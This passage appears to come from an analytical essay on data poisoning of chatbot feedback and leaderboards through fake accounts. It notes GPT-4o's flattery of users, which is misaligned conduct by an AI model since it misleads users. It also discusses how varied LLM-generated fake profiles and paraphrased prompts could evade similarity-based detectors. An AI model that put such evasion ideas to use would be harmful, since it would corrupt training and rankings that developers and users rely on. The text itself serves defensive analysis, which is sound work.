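Tests before release are good at finding broad changes, such as the drop in engagement in Meta's live test. They are much worse at finding a change that nobody thought to look for. They did not stop even GPT-4o's flattery, which affected ordinary conversations everywhere. If Eve's book comes up once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of a million conversations will include only about ten that mention it.

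Developers can limit the damage from a bad release by quickly undoing it once they know about it. OpenAI did this with a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but flattery is easy to notice, and users might never complain about a model that recommends a particular book slightly more often. Very short release cycles, like Cursor's, leave less time for testing but let the developer replace a bad version sooner.

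### Claims that rest on analogy alone

The claim that 1% of accounts could steer a chatbot has no direct support, because the figure comes from recommenders. The experiments on language models measured the share of training examples that was false, which is different from the share of accounts when a developer filters and samples the feedback first. Fake votes have no effect unless the developer selects them, even if there are a million, but 200 in a sample of 2,000 could matter a lot.

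There is also no evidence here of a market in fake chatbot feedback like the markets in Likes and product reviews. The incentive to fake feedback is clearest for leaderboards, which Fleisig and colleagues link to publicity, funding and revenue. An Amazon seller who buys reviews can watch the product's rating rise, but someone who pays to influence a model's training has to wait for the next version and can't easily tell whether the votes helped.

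The near-perfect precision of Facebook's group detectors may not carry over either, since votes on a chatbot usually have no item in common and an attack on an obscure subject might need only a few dozen accounts. Cost is an obstacle for certified defences. PORE trained 100,000 small recommenders, which would be too expensive to do with a large language model, although a developer might manage a few hundred small reward models.

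### Varied fakes and honest dissent

Language models could make fake feedback much harder to recognize. Detectors like PCA-VarSelect rely on fake profiles being more alike than real ones. If a language model gave each fake user a different personality and reading history, the fake profiles might no longer be unusually similar, and these detectors would miss them.

The same applies to pruning similar prompts, which might have removed most of the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. A language model can easily rewrite one question in a thousand ways. Min and colleagues found that their attack still raised rankings with prompts their classifier hadn't seen, so varied prompts don't necessarily make an attack fail. However, they took their prompts from public question collections and didn't test prompts written by a language model.

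Fake accounts that behave differently from one another must still favour the same thing to have an effect. They may also share devices, payment methods or registration dates, which better writing doesn't hide. Detectors that look for a common goal or common control should therefore remain more effective than those that look for similar behaviour, although the common goal will be harder to spot if every account pursues it in different words.

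As fakes become more varied, an operator may filter more aggressively, which would discard votes from honest minorities. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards unlikely results. If one model has won more than 70% of the time against another, the filter throws out every new vote for the weaker one. If 75% of honest people prefer the stronger model, the filter removes the votes of the other 25%, and the new data show unanimous agreement. Even with this filter, rigged votes raised the target model by six or seven places.

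Robust learning has a similar but milder effect. If 100 honest people split 60 to 40 and the developer sets aside the least likely 17% of votes as a precaution, the count becomes 60 to 23, and the majority's share rises from 60% to 72% even though nobody attacked. Training then amplifies the difference. Documentary fans have their own neighbourhood in a recommender, but the minority here does not, because everyone uses the same model.

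Protecting small groups can make them easier to control. Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering attackers who flood a leaderboard with Hungarian prompts by sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. Their data set has about 100,000 votes and 40 languages, so each language would have the influence of 2,500 votes. In a language with only 20 votes, each vote would count 125 times as much as before, and an attacker would need very few accounts to control the result. Requiring a minimum number of votes per group would reduce this risk, but the smallest languages would lose the protection of equal weighting.

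Real Hungarian speakers who prefer Reka Core would produce the same votes as an attacker who promotes it by asking questions in Hungarian. Account checks, such as how old an account is or whether one person controls several, are fairer to these speakers than filters on opinions, because people with unusual preferences can pass the checks as easily as anyone else. The checks exclude some newcomers and people who share a computer, but those people can qualify later without voting like the majority.
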